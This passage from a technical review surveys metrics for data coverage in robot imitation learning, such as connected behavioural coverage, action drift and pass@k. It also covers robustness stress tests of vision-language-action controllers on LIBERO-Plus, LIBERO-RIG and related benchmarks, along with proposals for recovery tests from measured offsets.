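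They tested this on two simulated tasks, with programs as the experts, by adding noise in two ways. The first disturbed the robot's movement but left the recorded actions clean. The second changed the expert's actions, and the changed actions were recorded as labels. They matched the noise levels so that both datasets had the same spread of states, which means any measure based on states alone would rate them equally.

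Noisy actions were substantially worse when data was scarce but only moderately worse when it was plentiful, since the errors averaged out. Disturbing the movement generally helped, although on the nut task too much noise spread the demonstrations too thinly. This fits the earlier finding that noise injection works when the recording keeps the intended action.

Belkhale and colleagues also measured human demonstrations of the nut and can tasks. They calculated how much actions varied among nearby states and how similar the states were to each other, where a lower similarity means more varied states:

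| Task and demonstrators | Success | Action variation | State similarity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut, proficient | 58% | 0.073 | 0.8 | 150 |
| Nut, better | 36% | 0.062 | 1.8 | 190 |
| Nut, okay | 12% | 0.099 | 1.7 | 250 |
| Nut, worse | 2% | 0.061 | 1.2 | 350 |
| Can, proficient | 96% | 0.051 | 1.0 | 115 |
| Can, better | 56% | 0.066 | 2.1 | 140 |
| Can, okay | 40% | 0.079 | 2.4 | 180 |
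| Can, worse | 22% | 0.063 | 2.0 | 300 |

The proficient sets contain 200 demonstrations and the others 100, so the fairest comparisons leave out the proficient sets. Policies trained on more varied states did not succeed more often, and on the nut task they succeeded less often. Action variation did not predict success reliably either, since the worst nut demonstrations had the lowest action variation. Belkhale and colleagues noticed that these demonstrators grasped different parts of the nut, which a measure of single actions probably misses.

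Ranking the four sets by demonstration length gave the correct order in both tasks. Length probably reflects the operators' skill here. It would be a poor measure of coverage of off-nominal states, because a demonstration that includes a dropped nut and a recovery is longer than a clean one.

The same concern applies to *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, in which Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) rank demonstrations by the smoothness of the gripper's path. They split the path into frequencies and add up the power across all of them, reasoning that jerky movements contain more high-frequency power. When they removed the worst-scoring half of a mixed set of can-task demonstrations, the average skill rating of the rest was 2.53 out of 3, compared with 1.99 after random removal.

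But there is a problem with the formula as published. If X(Ω) is the Fourier transform of the gripper positions x(t) over T steps, Parseval's theorem gives

$$\sum_\Omega \lVert X(\Omega)\rVert^2=T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x(t)\rVert^2$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the order of the positions, so a smooth path and a jerky one through the same points get the same score. Longer demonstrations usually get worse scores, so the method may work largely because it removes them.

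Qian and colleagues' success with more consistent generated data also fits the argument about consistency, although their comparison did not isolate it.

### Counting the moves between states

Neither spread nor consistency reveals whether the data shows how to get from a bad state to a good one. Kshitiz and colleagues measure this by dividing each recording into segments and noting the state at the start, u, and at the end, v. For a packing task, a state might be "cracker box in the medium tray". Their measure, connected behavioural coverage (CBC), is the number of distinct moves in a set D of demonstrations:

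$$\text{CBC}(D)=\bigl|\{(u_i,v_i): u_i\neq v_i\}\bigr|$$

A move counts once however often it appears, and moving from u to v is different from moving from v to u.

In their simulated packing data, the cracker box appears in the same four places in both datasets: on the table and in a small, a medium and a large tray. Ordinary demonstrations contain three distinct moves between these places, and β-Data, which they collected with an adversary disturbing the scene, contains seven. Here is one way this could happen:

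- **Three moves:** from the table to each tray.
- **Seven moves:** the same three, a move from each tray back to the table, and one from the large tray to the medium tray.

A measure based on which states occur would rate these datasets equally. But with only three moves, the data contains no example of taking the box out of a tray, so a robot that puts the box in the wrong tray has nothing to copy. With all seven, the robot can get the box from any place to any other by combining recorded moves. Getting from the small tray to the medium tray, for example, takes two moves by way of the table.

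The number of moves in a dataset does not guarantee a way out of the medium tray. Nine of the twelve possible moves start elsewhere, so a dataset could contain seven moves and none that leave the tray. Counting the pairs of places that some sequence of moves connects might be more informative. In the example, the smaller set connects 3 of 12 pairs and the larger one connects all 12.

For the same number of recorded hours, β-Data contained more moves in all three settings that Kshitiz and colleagues measured:

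| Setting | Ordinary demonstrations | β-Data |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated packing | 54 | 85 |
| Real packing | 72 | 125 |
| Real packing, using only the 82 states found in both datasets | 72 | 121 |
| LEGO disassembly | 15 | 19 |

The comparison on identical states is the most useful because it shows that β-Data mostly added new connections, not just new states. β-Data also gave higher success rates in all these settings, so the measure ranks the datasets in the same order as their success rates.

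It is less clear that the count predicts how much success will improve. β-Data had 74% more moves in real packing and only 27% more in LEGO disassembly, but the largest improvement on the real robots was on a LEGO task. Each setting also had only two datasets, so some other difference between them could explain the improvement.

CBC also leaves out much of what its inventors want to capture. They say good coverage includes several physical ways to make a move, such as different grasps, but CBC counts ten different grasps as one move if they all take the box from the same tray to the same table.

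### Coverage of the changes that affect the controller

The measures so far do not depend on the controller, although a change that confuses one controller may leave another unaffected. *It's Not Just More Demos* introduces a measure of visual coverage based on the controller's own actions. The researchers take a recorded moment and change something that should not matter, such as the lighting or the colour of the table. They then compare the action a^c that the controller chooses for the original image with the action a^n for the changed one. For a recorded stretch T_i, the "action drift" is

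$$d_i=\frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{t\in T_i}\lVert a^n_{i,t}-a^c_{i,t}\rVert$$

after rescaling so that each part of the action has a similar range. The correct action is the same in both images, so a large drift suggests that the controller is reacting to something irrelevant.

In simulation, the researchers tested one controller on each of two tasks under 22 changed conditions. The rank correlation between drift and failure was 0.95 for stacking cubes and 0.88 for passing a cube between two arms. Measuring drift therefore identified the difficult conditions without test runs, but it required a trained controller.

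The researchers also used drift to choose extra training examples. Choosing the examples with the highest drift can be wasteful. Suppose that two lighting changes both make the arm reach too far left, while a new tablecloth makes the gripper close early. After training on one lighting change, the other may add little, even if it has a higher drift than the tablecloth. The method therefore looks for a small set R that represents the different kinds of reaction, by maximising

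$$\sum_i w_i\max_{j\in R}A(r_i,r_j)$$

where r_i summarises how the action changed in example i, A measures the similarity of two such changes, and w can give more weight to examples with high drift. Average success across the 22 conditions was as follows:

| Added training examples | Passing a cube (20 examples) | Stacking cubes (30 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 32% |
| Random | 56% | 60% |
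| Highest drift | 74% | 63% |
| Best coverage of reactions | 96% | 76% |
| A much larger random set | 100% | 89% |

Within the small budgets, covering different reactions worked best on both tasks. These figures are averages over three training runs, and the researchers do not claim statistical significance. The examples also came from the same kinds of visual change as the tests. When the tests used new colours, shadows and objects, the large random sets did best, which suggests that careful selection cannot make up for a narrow pool of candidates.

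*It's Not Just More Demos* also notes that errors can build up during a run even when the drift is small. The method applies only to changes that don't affect the correct action. It can compare a red tablecloth with a blue one, but it can't assess coverage of a dropped cup, because the robot should act differently after dropping it.

### Success within k attempts

Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, measure the range of situations that a trained controller can handle. They run it k times from the same starting condition and check whether at least one attempt succeeds. If q(c) is the probability of success in one attempt from condition c, then

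$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_c\bigl[1-(1-q(c))^k\bigr]$$

For k = 1, this is the ordinary success rate. For large k, it is close to the share of starting conditions from which the controller can succeed at all.

The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose there are two equally common starting conditions, and we compare the same controller at an earlier and a later stage of training:

| Stage | Easy start | Hard start | Average success | pass@10 |
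|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 60% | 20% | 40% | 95% |
| Later | 95% | 1% | 48% | 55% |

The later version has a higher average because it became much more reliable from the easy start, but it has almost lost the ability to succeed from the hard one. In 100 practice attempts from each start, we would expect the earlier version to succeed 20 times from the hard start and the later version only once. Further training on successful attempts would then include far fewer examples from the hard start.

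Sun and colleagues ran each saved version of a controller 32 times from each of 500 starting conditions on a simulated threading task. Late in training, more conditions had high success counts than earlier, but more also had no successes. The demonstrations were the same throughout training, so a measure of the dataset alone could not have detected this change. The evidence suggests that the controller was starting to memorise its training examples, especially where there were few of them.

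They then compared an earlier version with the final one. The two had similar average success, but the earlier one had a higher pass@k for large k. After collecting the same number of practice runs from each, they added the successes to the original data and trained new controllers:

| Task | Practice by earlier version: average / pass@32 | Practice by final version: average / pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
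| Threading | 37.1% / 88.6% | 32.1% / 81.2% |
| Mug clean-up | 55.8% / 91.4% | 50.2% / 86.6% |

The earlier version was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning and for training on new demonstrations of target tasks. It did better on four of five tasks with one reinforcement learning method that changes the whole controller. So pass@k provides information about later training that average success does not, at least when the averages are similar. Sun and colleagues found no general rule for much earlier versions with lower average success, though on some tasks these did best after enough practice.

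Measuring pass@k takes many runs from identical starting conditions, which is rarely practical on a real robot. Sun and colleagues therefore propose a substitute that uses held-out demonstrations. At each recorded state, they sample many actions from the controller and measure each one's distance from the expert's action. The smallest distances show whether the controller can still produce a good action, and the largest show how often it produces a bad one. They then select the stage of training that best balances the two. On the threading task with 200 demonstrations, this method selected the same stage as a similar rule based on pass@k.

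On a real robot pushing a T-shaped block, the version chosen by this rule had an average success rate 10 percentage points higher than the final version. Its pass@5 was 20 points higher, meaning it succeeded at least once in five attempts from four more of the 20 starting positions. Because the average improved too, this test supports the selection rule but doesn't isolate the value of broader coverage.

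### Small samples, inventors and the choice of representation

Each point in a correlation between coverage and success requires a dataset and at least one trained controller, so most studies have few points. A rank correlation of 0.50 would need about 17 datasets to be statistically significant at the 5% level, more than twice as many as Park and colleagues had. More test runs per controller would make each success rate more accurate but would not add points to the correlation.

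Researchers have also mostly tested these measures in the papers that introduced or adapted them, often alongside a dataset or method that the measure favours. They could therefore choose a version that gives favourable results, even unintentionally. Park and colleagues adapted PGDG's description of a run but left out the actions, because some generators produce much smoother actions than others. This was reasonable, but a different choice could have changed the rankings. Sojib and colleagues cite two studies in which another ranking method, DemInf, correlated only weakly with the success of the trained controllers, although both studies proposed rival methods.

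The results also depend on which differences between demonstrations the representation captures. When Sirigiri and colleagues replaced their signature kernel with another method of comparing movements, the selected demonstrations were no better than random ones. Kshitiz and colleagues checked their choice of representation by replacing object locations with groups of similar images. β-Data still contained more moves between groups, but the size of its advantage depended on the number of groups.

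A representation can leave out something that strongly affects the robot's behavior. Sirigiri and colleagues recorded a drawer-opening task under five lighting conditions, but FAKTUAL did not distinguish between them, probably because its image features carried little information about overall brightness. In Cowling's trials, a change in lighting had a large effect. The Diffusion Policy controllers trained with the idle start moved the arm in 2 of 50 runs in ordinary room light and in 16 of 50 in brighter light.

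## Stress tests of trained controllers under changed conditions

A stress test begins with a task that a trained controller already performs well. Researchers change one factor, such as the camera angle, by a set amount and keep the goal and the success check the same. They then compare the controller's success rate with its rate on the unchanged task. The test doesn't require the training data, so anyone with a copy of the controller can run it.

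If p₀ is the success rate on the unchanged task and p₁ the rate after the change, there are two common ways to report the damage:

$$\text{drop}=p_0-p_1,\qquad \text{share retained}=\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

The number of percentage points lost and the share of success retained can rank controllers differently. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) averaged success over 22 kinds of disturbance. UniVLA's success rate fell from 79.0% to 39.7%, and AVA-VLA's fell from 95.0% to 49.7%. UniVLA lost fewer percentage points (39 against 45) but retained a smaller share of its original success rate (50% against 52%). The absolute success rate still matters most to someone choosing a robot, because a controller that retains all of a 30% success rate still fails 70% of the time.

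Most of these tests build on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in which a single robot arm moves household objects, such as putting a bowl on a stove. Many recent controllers succeed more than 95% of the time on the standard version, so it barely distinguishes between them.

### Seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven factors and tested ten openly available controllers, including four versions of OpenVLA and two of π0. The table gives success rates in percent:

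| Factor | What changes | Average of ten | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard LIBERO | 90.6 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera | Distance, position or angle of the outside camera | 28.5 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Robot start | Initial joint angles of the arm | 30.5 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Image noise | Blur and other distortions | 50.8 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a moved target | 60.9 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
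| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 61.0 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Instruction | A language model rewrites the wording | 65.3 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Background | Textures of the room and table | 67.5 | 92.4 | 78.5 |

Fei and colleagues summarise the worst results as a fall from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. That summary fits π0 well, but OpenVLA-OFT stayed above 30% for every factor. Some of the changes were also fairly large. For example, the camera could move to twice its usual distance or up to 75 degrees around the scene.

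The robot-start factor most closely resembles the off-nominal states in earlier sections, because the arm begins in a pose that its demonstrations may not contain and needs different movements to reach the object.

Part of the difference between controllers comes from their cameras. OpenVLA-OFT also uses a wrist camera, which the test did not change. A version without the wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8% of runs with a changed outside camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside view, three controllers with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs.

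The fairly good results for rewritten instructions are misleading. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks that involved putting a named object in a basket. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object. A controller can therefore pass a test of irrelevant changes to an input by ignoring that input. To detect this, researchers also need to test changes that should alter the robot's behaviour.

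### Training on the same kinds of change

Fei and colleagues then generated over 20,000 successful demonstrations in varied scenes and used them to train OpenVLA-OFT further. These are its success rates before and after, in percent:

| Factor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Robot start | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Image noise | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| Layout | 68.7 | 77.6 |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 |
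| Instruction | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| All variants | 67.9 | 79.5 |

The extra data nearly closed the gap for camera changes, much as recording in more rooms helped controllers work in new rooms. It helped little with unfamiliar starting poses. Five of the other controllers did better from those poses without the extra data, and UniVLA reached 46.2%.

One plausible explanation is that a camera change leaves the correct movement the same, so the controller only has to learn that two images show the same situation, while an unfamiliar pose needs its own movement. Fei and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they had no comparison controller trained on the same amount of extra data without the variation. The same software produced both the training and test changes, so the camera result may not hold for other kinds of camera change.

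### Results in late 2026

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six newer controllers on the full LIBERO-Plus test three times each. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, ran one controller of their own, trained only on standard LIBERO, once on each of the 10,030 variants. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Factor | Average of six | π0.5 | RoboSeed controller |
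|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 96.5 | 96.8 |
| Camera | 58.3 | 70.6 | 65.7 |
| Robot start | 60.4 | 75.1 | 60.8 |
| Image noise | 82.5 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Layout | 80.0 | 86.5 | 79.1 |
| Lighting | 95.4 | 96.8 | 94.9 |
| Background | 87.8 | 95.8 | 94.1 |

Newer controllers perform much better under changed conditions than those of 2025, but camera and starting pose are still their weakest points on average. The six controllers scored within 1.6 points of each other on the standard tasks, but their averages across the six changed factors ranged from 70.7% to 85.3%, with π0.5 the highest. Their individual weaknesses also differed widely. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in only 38.4% of runs with a changed starting pose, and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 in 40.2% with a changed camera. Wang and colleagues treat the results for three of the six, including Xiaomi-Robotics-0, as provisional because they have not fully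 confirmed that those runs followed the official procedure.

### Why two scores near 80% can mean different things

Ma and colleagues report 80.03% for their controller over all variants, and Fei and colleagues report 79.5% for theirs after the extra training. The totals are close, but Fei's controller did far better with camera changes (92.8% against 65.7%) and far worse from unfamiliar poses (30.3% against 60.8%). It had also been trained on the kinds of change in the test, whereas Ma's had not. Fei's score therefore mostly reflects learning from varied data, while Ma's reflects how well a controller performs without it.

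The averages also use different formulas. Ma and colleagues weight every variant equally and include rewritten instructions, while Wang and colleagues exclude instructions and weight the other six factors equally. Ma's controller would score 80.8% by Wang's formula, so the choice makes little difference here, but it could matter more for a controller with one severe weakness.

The choice of test variants can change a result even within one paper. In Fei and colleagues' first analysis, the version of OpenVLA-OFT that they later retrained had a 30.6% success rate from changed starting poses. Its success rate from changed poses was 21.7% on their final benchmark, for which they filtered and rebalanced the tasks.

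Two tests of the same factor can also disagree. Wang and colleagues measured sensitivity to wording with LIBERO-Plus and with a separate set of paraphrases, and Cosmos Policy ranked second of six on one and fifth on the other. A fair comparison needs the same variants, the same scoring rule and a statement of which changes each controller saw in training.

### Faults in the robot's hardware

The LIBERO-Plus changes mostly affect what the robot sees. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead varied 11 properties of the robot and its set-up, each at five levels of severity. They tested nine controllers with 500 runs per condition. For the eight controllers that completed all four groups of tasks, pooled success fell from 93.2% to 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. The loss was less than 5% of normal performance only at the lowest level, which had faults such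 as a 2-degree camera twist.

Cui and colleagues also tested OFT-Plus, the controller that Fei's team had trained on varied scenes, alongside ordinary OpenVLA-OFT. In this table, the eight-controller column gives success at the middle level, and the last two columns average all five levels:

| Fault | Middle level | Eight controllers | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside camera moved | 20 degrees around the scene | 44.8% | 59.0% | 78.7% |
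| Outside camera twisted | 10 degrees | 59.6% | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| Wrist camera moved | 4 degrees and 10 mm | 89.0% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Robot base moved | 5 cm and 10 degrees | 69.2% | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| Movements rotated | 10 degrees | 75.2% | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| Movements too large or small | 20% | 90.8% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Wrong control rate | 50 commands a second instead of 20 | 78.6% | 66.1% | 65.3% |

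Training on visual changes helped with faults in the outside camera but not with faults that leave the image unchanged, such as rotated movements. It also didn't help with the wrist camera fault, which is visible. The training had varied the outside camera but not the wrist camera, so robustness seems to depend on whether the data covered the particular fault.

A rotated movement is a small, persistent error, which independent noise covers poorly. If the robot's calibration is off by 10 degrees, every 10 cm movement ends about 1.7 cm to the side. The task is still possible. Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations with the opposite rotation added to each command, and the replays succeeded about as often as on a normal robot. The controller X-VLA scored 96.8% under this fault, compared with 97.6% normally. It outputs a target position instead of a movement, so the arm can keep closing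 the remaining gap. Its training data also differed from that of the other controllers, so the output format may not fully explain the result.

The control-rate tests show a drawback of action chunks. OpenVLA-OFT predicts eight actions and executes them all before taking a new observation. This takes 0.4 seconds at 20 commands a second, but 1.6 seconds at 5 a second. Each command also moves the arm further at the slower rate because it has longer to act. In a smaller follow-up, success at the slower rate was only 10% of normal. This figure rose to 80% when the controller took a new observation every 0.4 seconds, but only to 21% when it had four times as long to complete the task.

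Cui and colleagues also trained OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations replayed with random camera placements. This improved its handling of camera changes on the two groups of short tasks that supplied the demonstrations, but did not improve results for movement faults. In one version, success on normal long tasks fell to 69%, so adding coverage of one factor can displace other useful training.

### Hidden objects, pose errors and delays

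Chen and colleagues' tests add disturbances during the run, at three strengths. They averaged the share of success retained over seven controllers and the three strengths. The share was 32.7% when a shape hid part of the image, 39.1% with noise in the reported position and angle of the gripper, and 47.7% when actions took effect late. These are π0.5's success rates for those disturbances and two others, starting from 97.0% without any:

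| Disturbance | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20% or 40% of the image hidden | 62.0% | 45.0% | 21.5% |
| Gripper position noise of 1, 3 or 5 cm, with angle noise | 68.5% | 48.0% | 31.0% |
| Actions 1, 3 or 5 steps late | 72.5% | 63.5% | 35.0% |
| Brighter or darker light | 74.0% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| 1, 3 or 5 extra objects | 75.5% | 82.0% | 93.0% |

In the top three rows, success falls steadily as the disturbance grows, as expected. In the other two rows it does not. Slightly different lighting lowered success by 23 points, but much stronger changes lowered it no further, and the robot did better with five extra objects than with one. Even the mildest form of every disturbance lowered π0.5's success by at least 21 points. Some other difference between the normal and disturbed runs may therefore have contributed, so the change from mild to strong disturbance is more trustworthy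 than the total drop.

The result for gripper noise also conflicts with Cui and colleagues' finding. In their test, π0.5 succeeded 96.8% of the time with 5 cm of noise, almost the same as without it. Their angle noise was smaller (8 degrees instead of 15), but that seems unlikely to explain a difference of 66 percentage points. The two tests may have added noise at different places in the system. In the π0.5 test, Cui and colleagues corrupted only the report that the controller receives. When they instead put 2 cm of noise into the lower-level program that moves the arm, OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of tasks fell to 47%. It is unclear whether Chen and colleagues' noise affected the arm in this way.

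The papers also treat delay differently. In Cui and colleagues' pilot study, a delay of 0.4 seconds reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success from 97% to 1%, more than any other fault they tried. They left delay out of their final scores because an engineer can fix it without changing the controller, by making the robot wait for the arm to settle before planning again. Waiting works when objects are stationary, but it would not help a robot catch something rolling off a table.

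### Choosing which real-world conditions to test

A real robot can't practically run thousands of variants for every new controller. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, developed a way to choose the most informative ones:

1. The robot runs 30 randomly chosen conditions, and a person scores each run by how far it got.
2. A statistical model learns to predict the score in every untested condition, along with its own uncertainty.
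3. The robot runs the condition that should reduce the uncertainty most.
4. The model updates, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until the robot has completed 100 runs.

One version of the model consists of several neural networks trained from different random starting values. It selects test conditions where each network makes a confident prediction but the predictions differ, since the result will show which networks are wrong.

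To check the method, Liao and colleagues first ran a version of π0 under every workable combination of object position, table height and camera position. This took 2,331 runs on three tasks, at about a minute each. They then used the recorded runs to simulate a comparison with random testing, assuming that the robot would behave the same way if it repeated a condition. The method typically needed 20 to 40 fewer runs out of 100 to match the accuracy of random testing.

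Performance was most sensitive to changes in the object's position (about 15 cm), then the camera (about 75 cm), then the table height (about 2.5 cm). This order depends on the size of the changes. The controller did much worse at the lowest table height than at the highest, even though it had the same number of demonstrations at each.

When Liao and colleagues added data, the conditions with the worst scores were no better places to add it than others. Some regions were harder to improve, and scores in some conditions fell despite the extra training. The researchers point out that a low score doesn't show whether a condition needs more examples or whether more examples would have little effect there. A map of failures can't show by itself where new demonstrations would be useful, because that also depends on how each one would affect the other conditions.

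### Combined changes and rare failures

A new workplace usually differs from the training scenes in several ways at once. If two changes act independently, their combined effect can be predicted by multiplying the fraction of successes that each preserves. For example, if a camera change preserves 60% of successes and a new starting pose preserves 40%, the two together would preserve 24%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs per pair, and found that success was consistently lower than this method predicts.

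Liao and colleagues found that the losses roughly add up. This may be consistent with Fei's result, because adding losses always predicts a lower score than multiplying shares. For two changes that each lower the score by 20%, adding predicts a score of 60% instead of 64%. The two rules differ a lot when the losses are larger, and in the 60% and 40% example, adding predicts a score of zero.

Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impossible. Seven factors, each either left unchanged or set to one of five levels, give 279,936 combinations. A statistical model can estimate the results for many untested combinations, but only if the controller performs similarly under similar conditions. The model could easily miss a failure that occurs only when a shadow falls across a particular handle.

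Rare failures are hard to find even when test conditions stay the same. If a robot completes 500 runs without failing, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.6% (the upper 95% confidence limit). At that rate, a robot that does a thousand tasks a day would fail about six times daily.

A final success rate also shows little about how errors build up during a run. Of two controllers with the same score, one may fail because it never finds the object and the other because it drifts slightly and can't get back. Changing the lighting doesn't distinguish these failures. To measure recovery, researchers have to move the robot off course by a known amount and check whether it returns.

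### Starting the controller at measured offsets

Kieto proposed a test of this kind for his driving network, whose training runs started no more than 25 cm from the lane centre.

The test could work as follows:

1. Place the car at a series of distances from the lane centre, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 metres, and repeat this for several angles.
2. Run the controller perhaps 50 times from each offset, on different stretches of road.
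3. Count a recovery if the car gets back to within 25 cm of the centre in ten seconds and stays there for another five, without a collision.
4. Plot the share of recoveries against the size of the offset.

With 50 runs, a measured rate of 50% would be uncertain by about ±14 percentage points. Repeating the runs from identical starts would also give the controller's pass@k at each offset.

If recovery drops sharply just beyond 25 cm, the training data probably limits recovery. A gradual decline would suggest that the controller has learned a more general way to steer back. Comparing the recovery curves of networks trained with and without offsets, as Kieto suggests, would test the effect of coverage directly.

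The expert should start from the same positions, because some offsets may be impossible to correct. In the one-dimensional system used earlier, x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), suppose actions are limited to a magnitude of 0.1. From x = 0.9, the strongest correction brings the state to 0.89, and further corrections can bring it to zero. From x = 1.1, the same correction leaves the state at 1.11, so no controller can recover. Including such starts would make every controller look worse for reasons unrelated to its training.

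A car that starts at an offset, like ChauffeurNet's shifted cars, lacks the recent motion of a car that drifted there. Kieto's network uses sensor data from the last five moments. After a reset, the software fills all five with copies of the first moment's data, so the network has no record of how the car reached its position. Researchers could also create each offset by briefly overriding the steering during a normal drive, then returning control to the network with its real sensor history.

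The same test would work for a robot arm. LIBERO-Plus already varies the starting pose by different amounts, so researchers could plot success against the size of the change instead of reporting one average. They could also move the gripper off course halfway through a task, when it may be holding something and a wrong movement is harder to undo.
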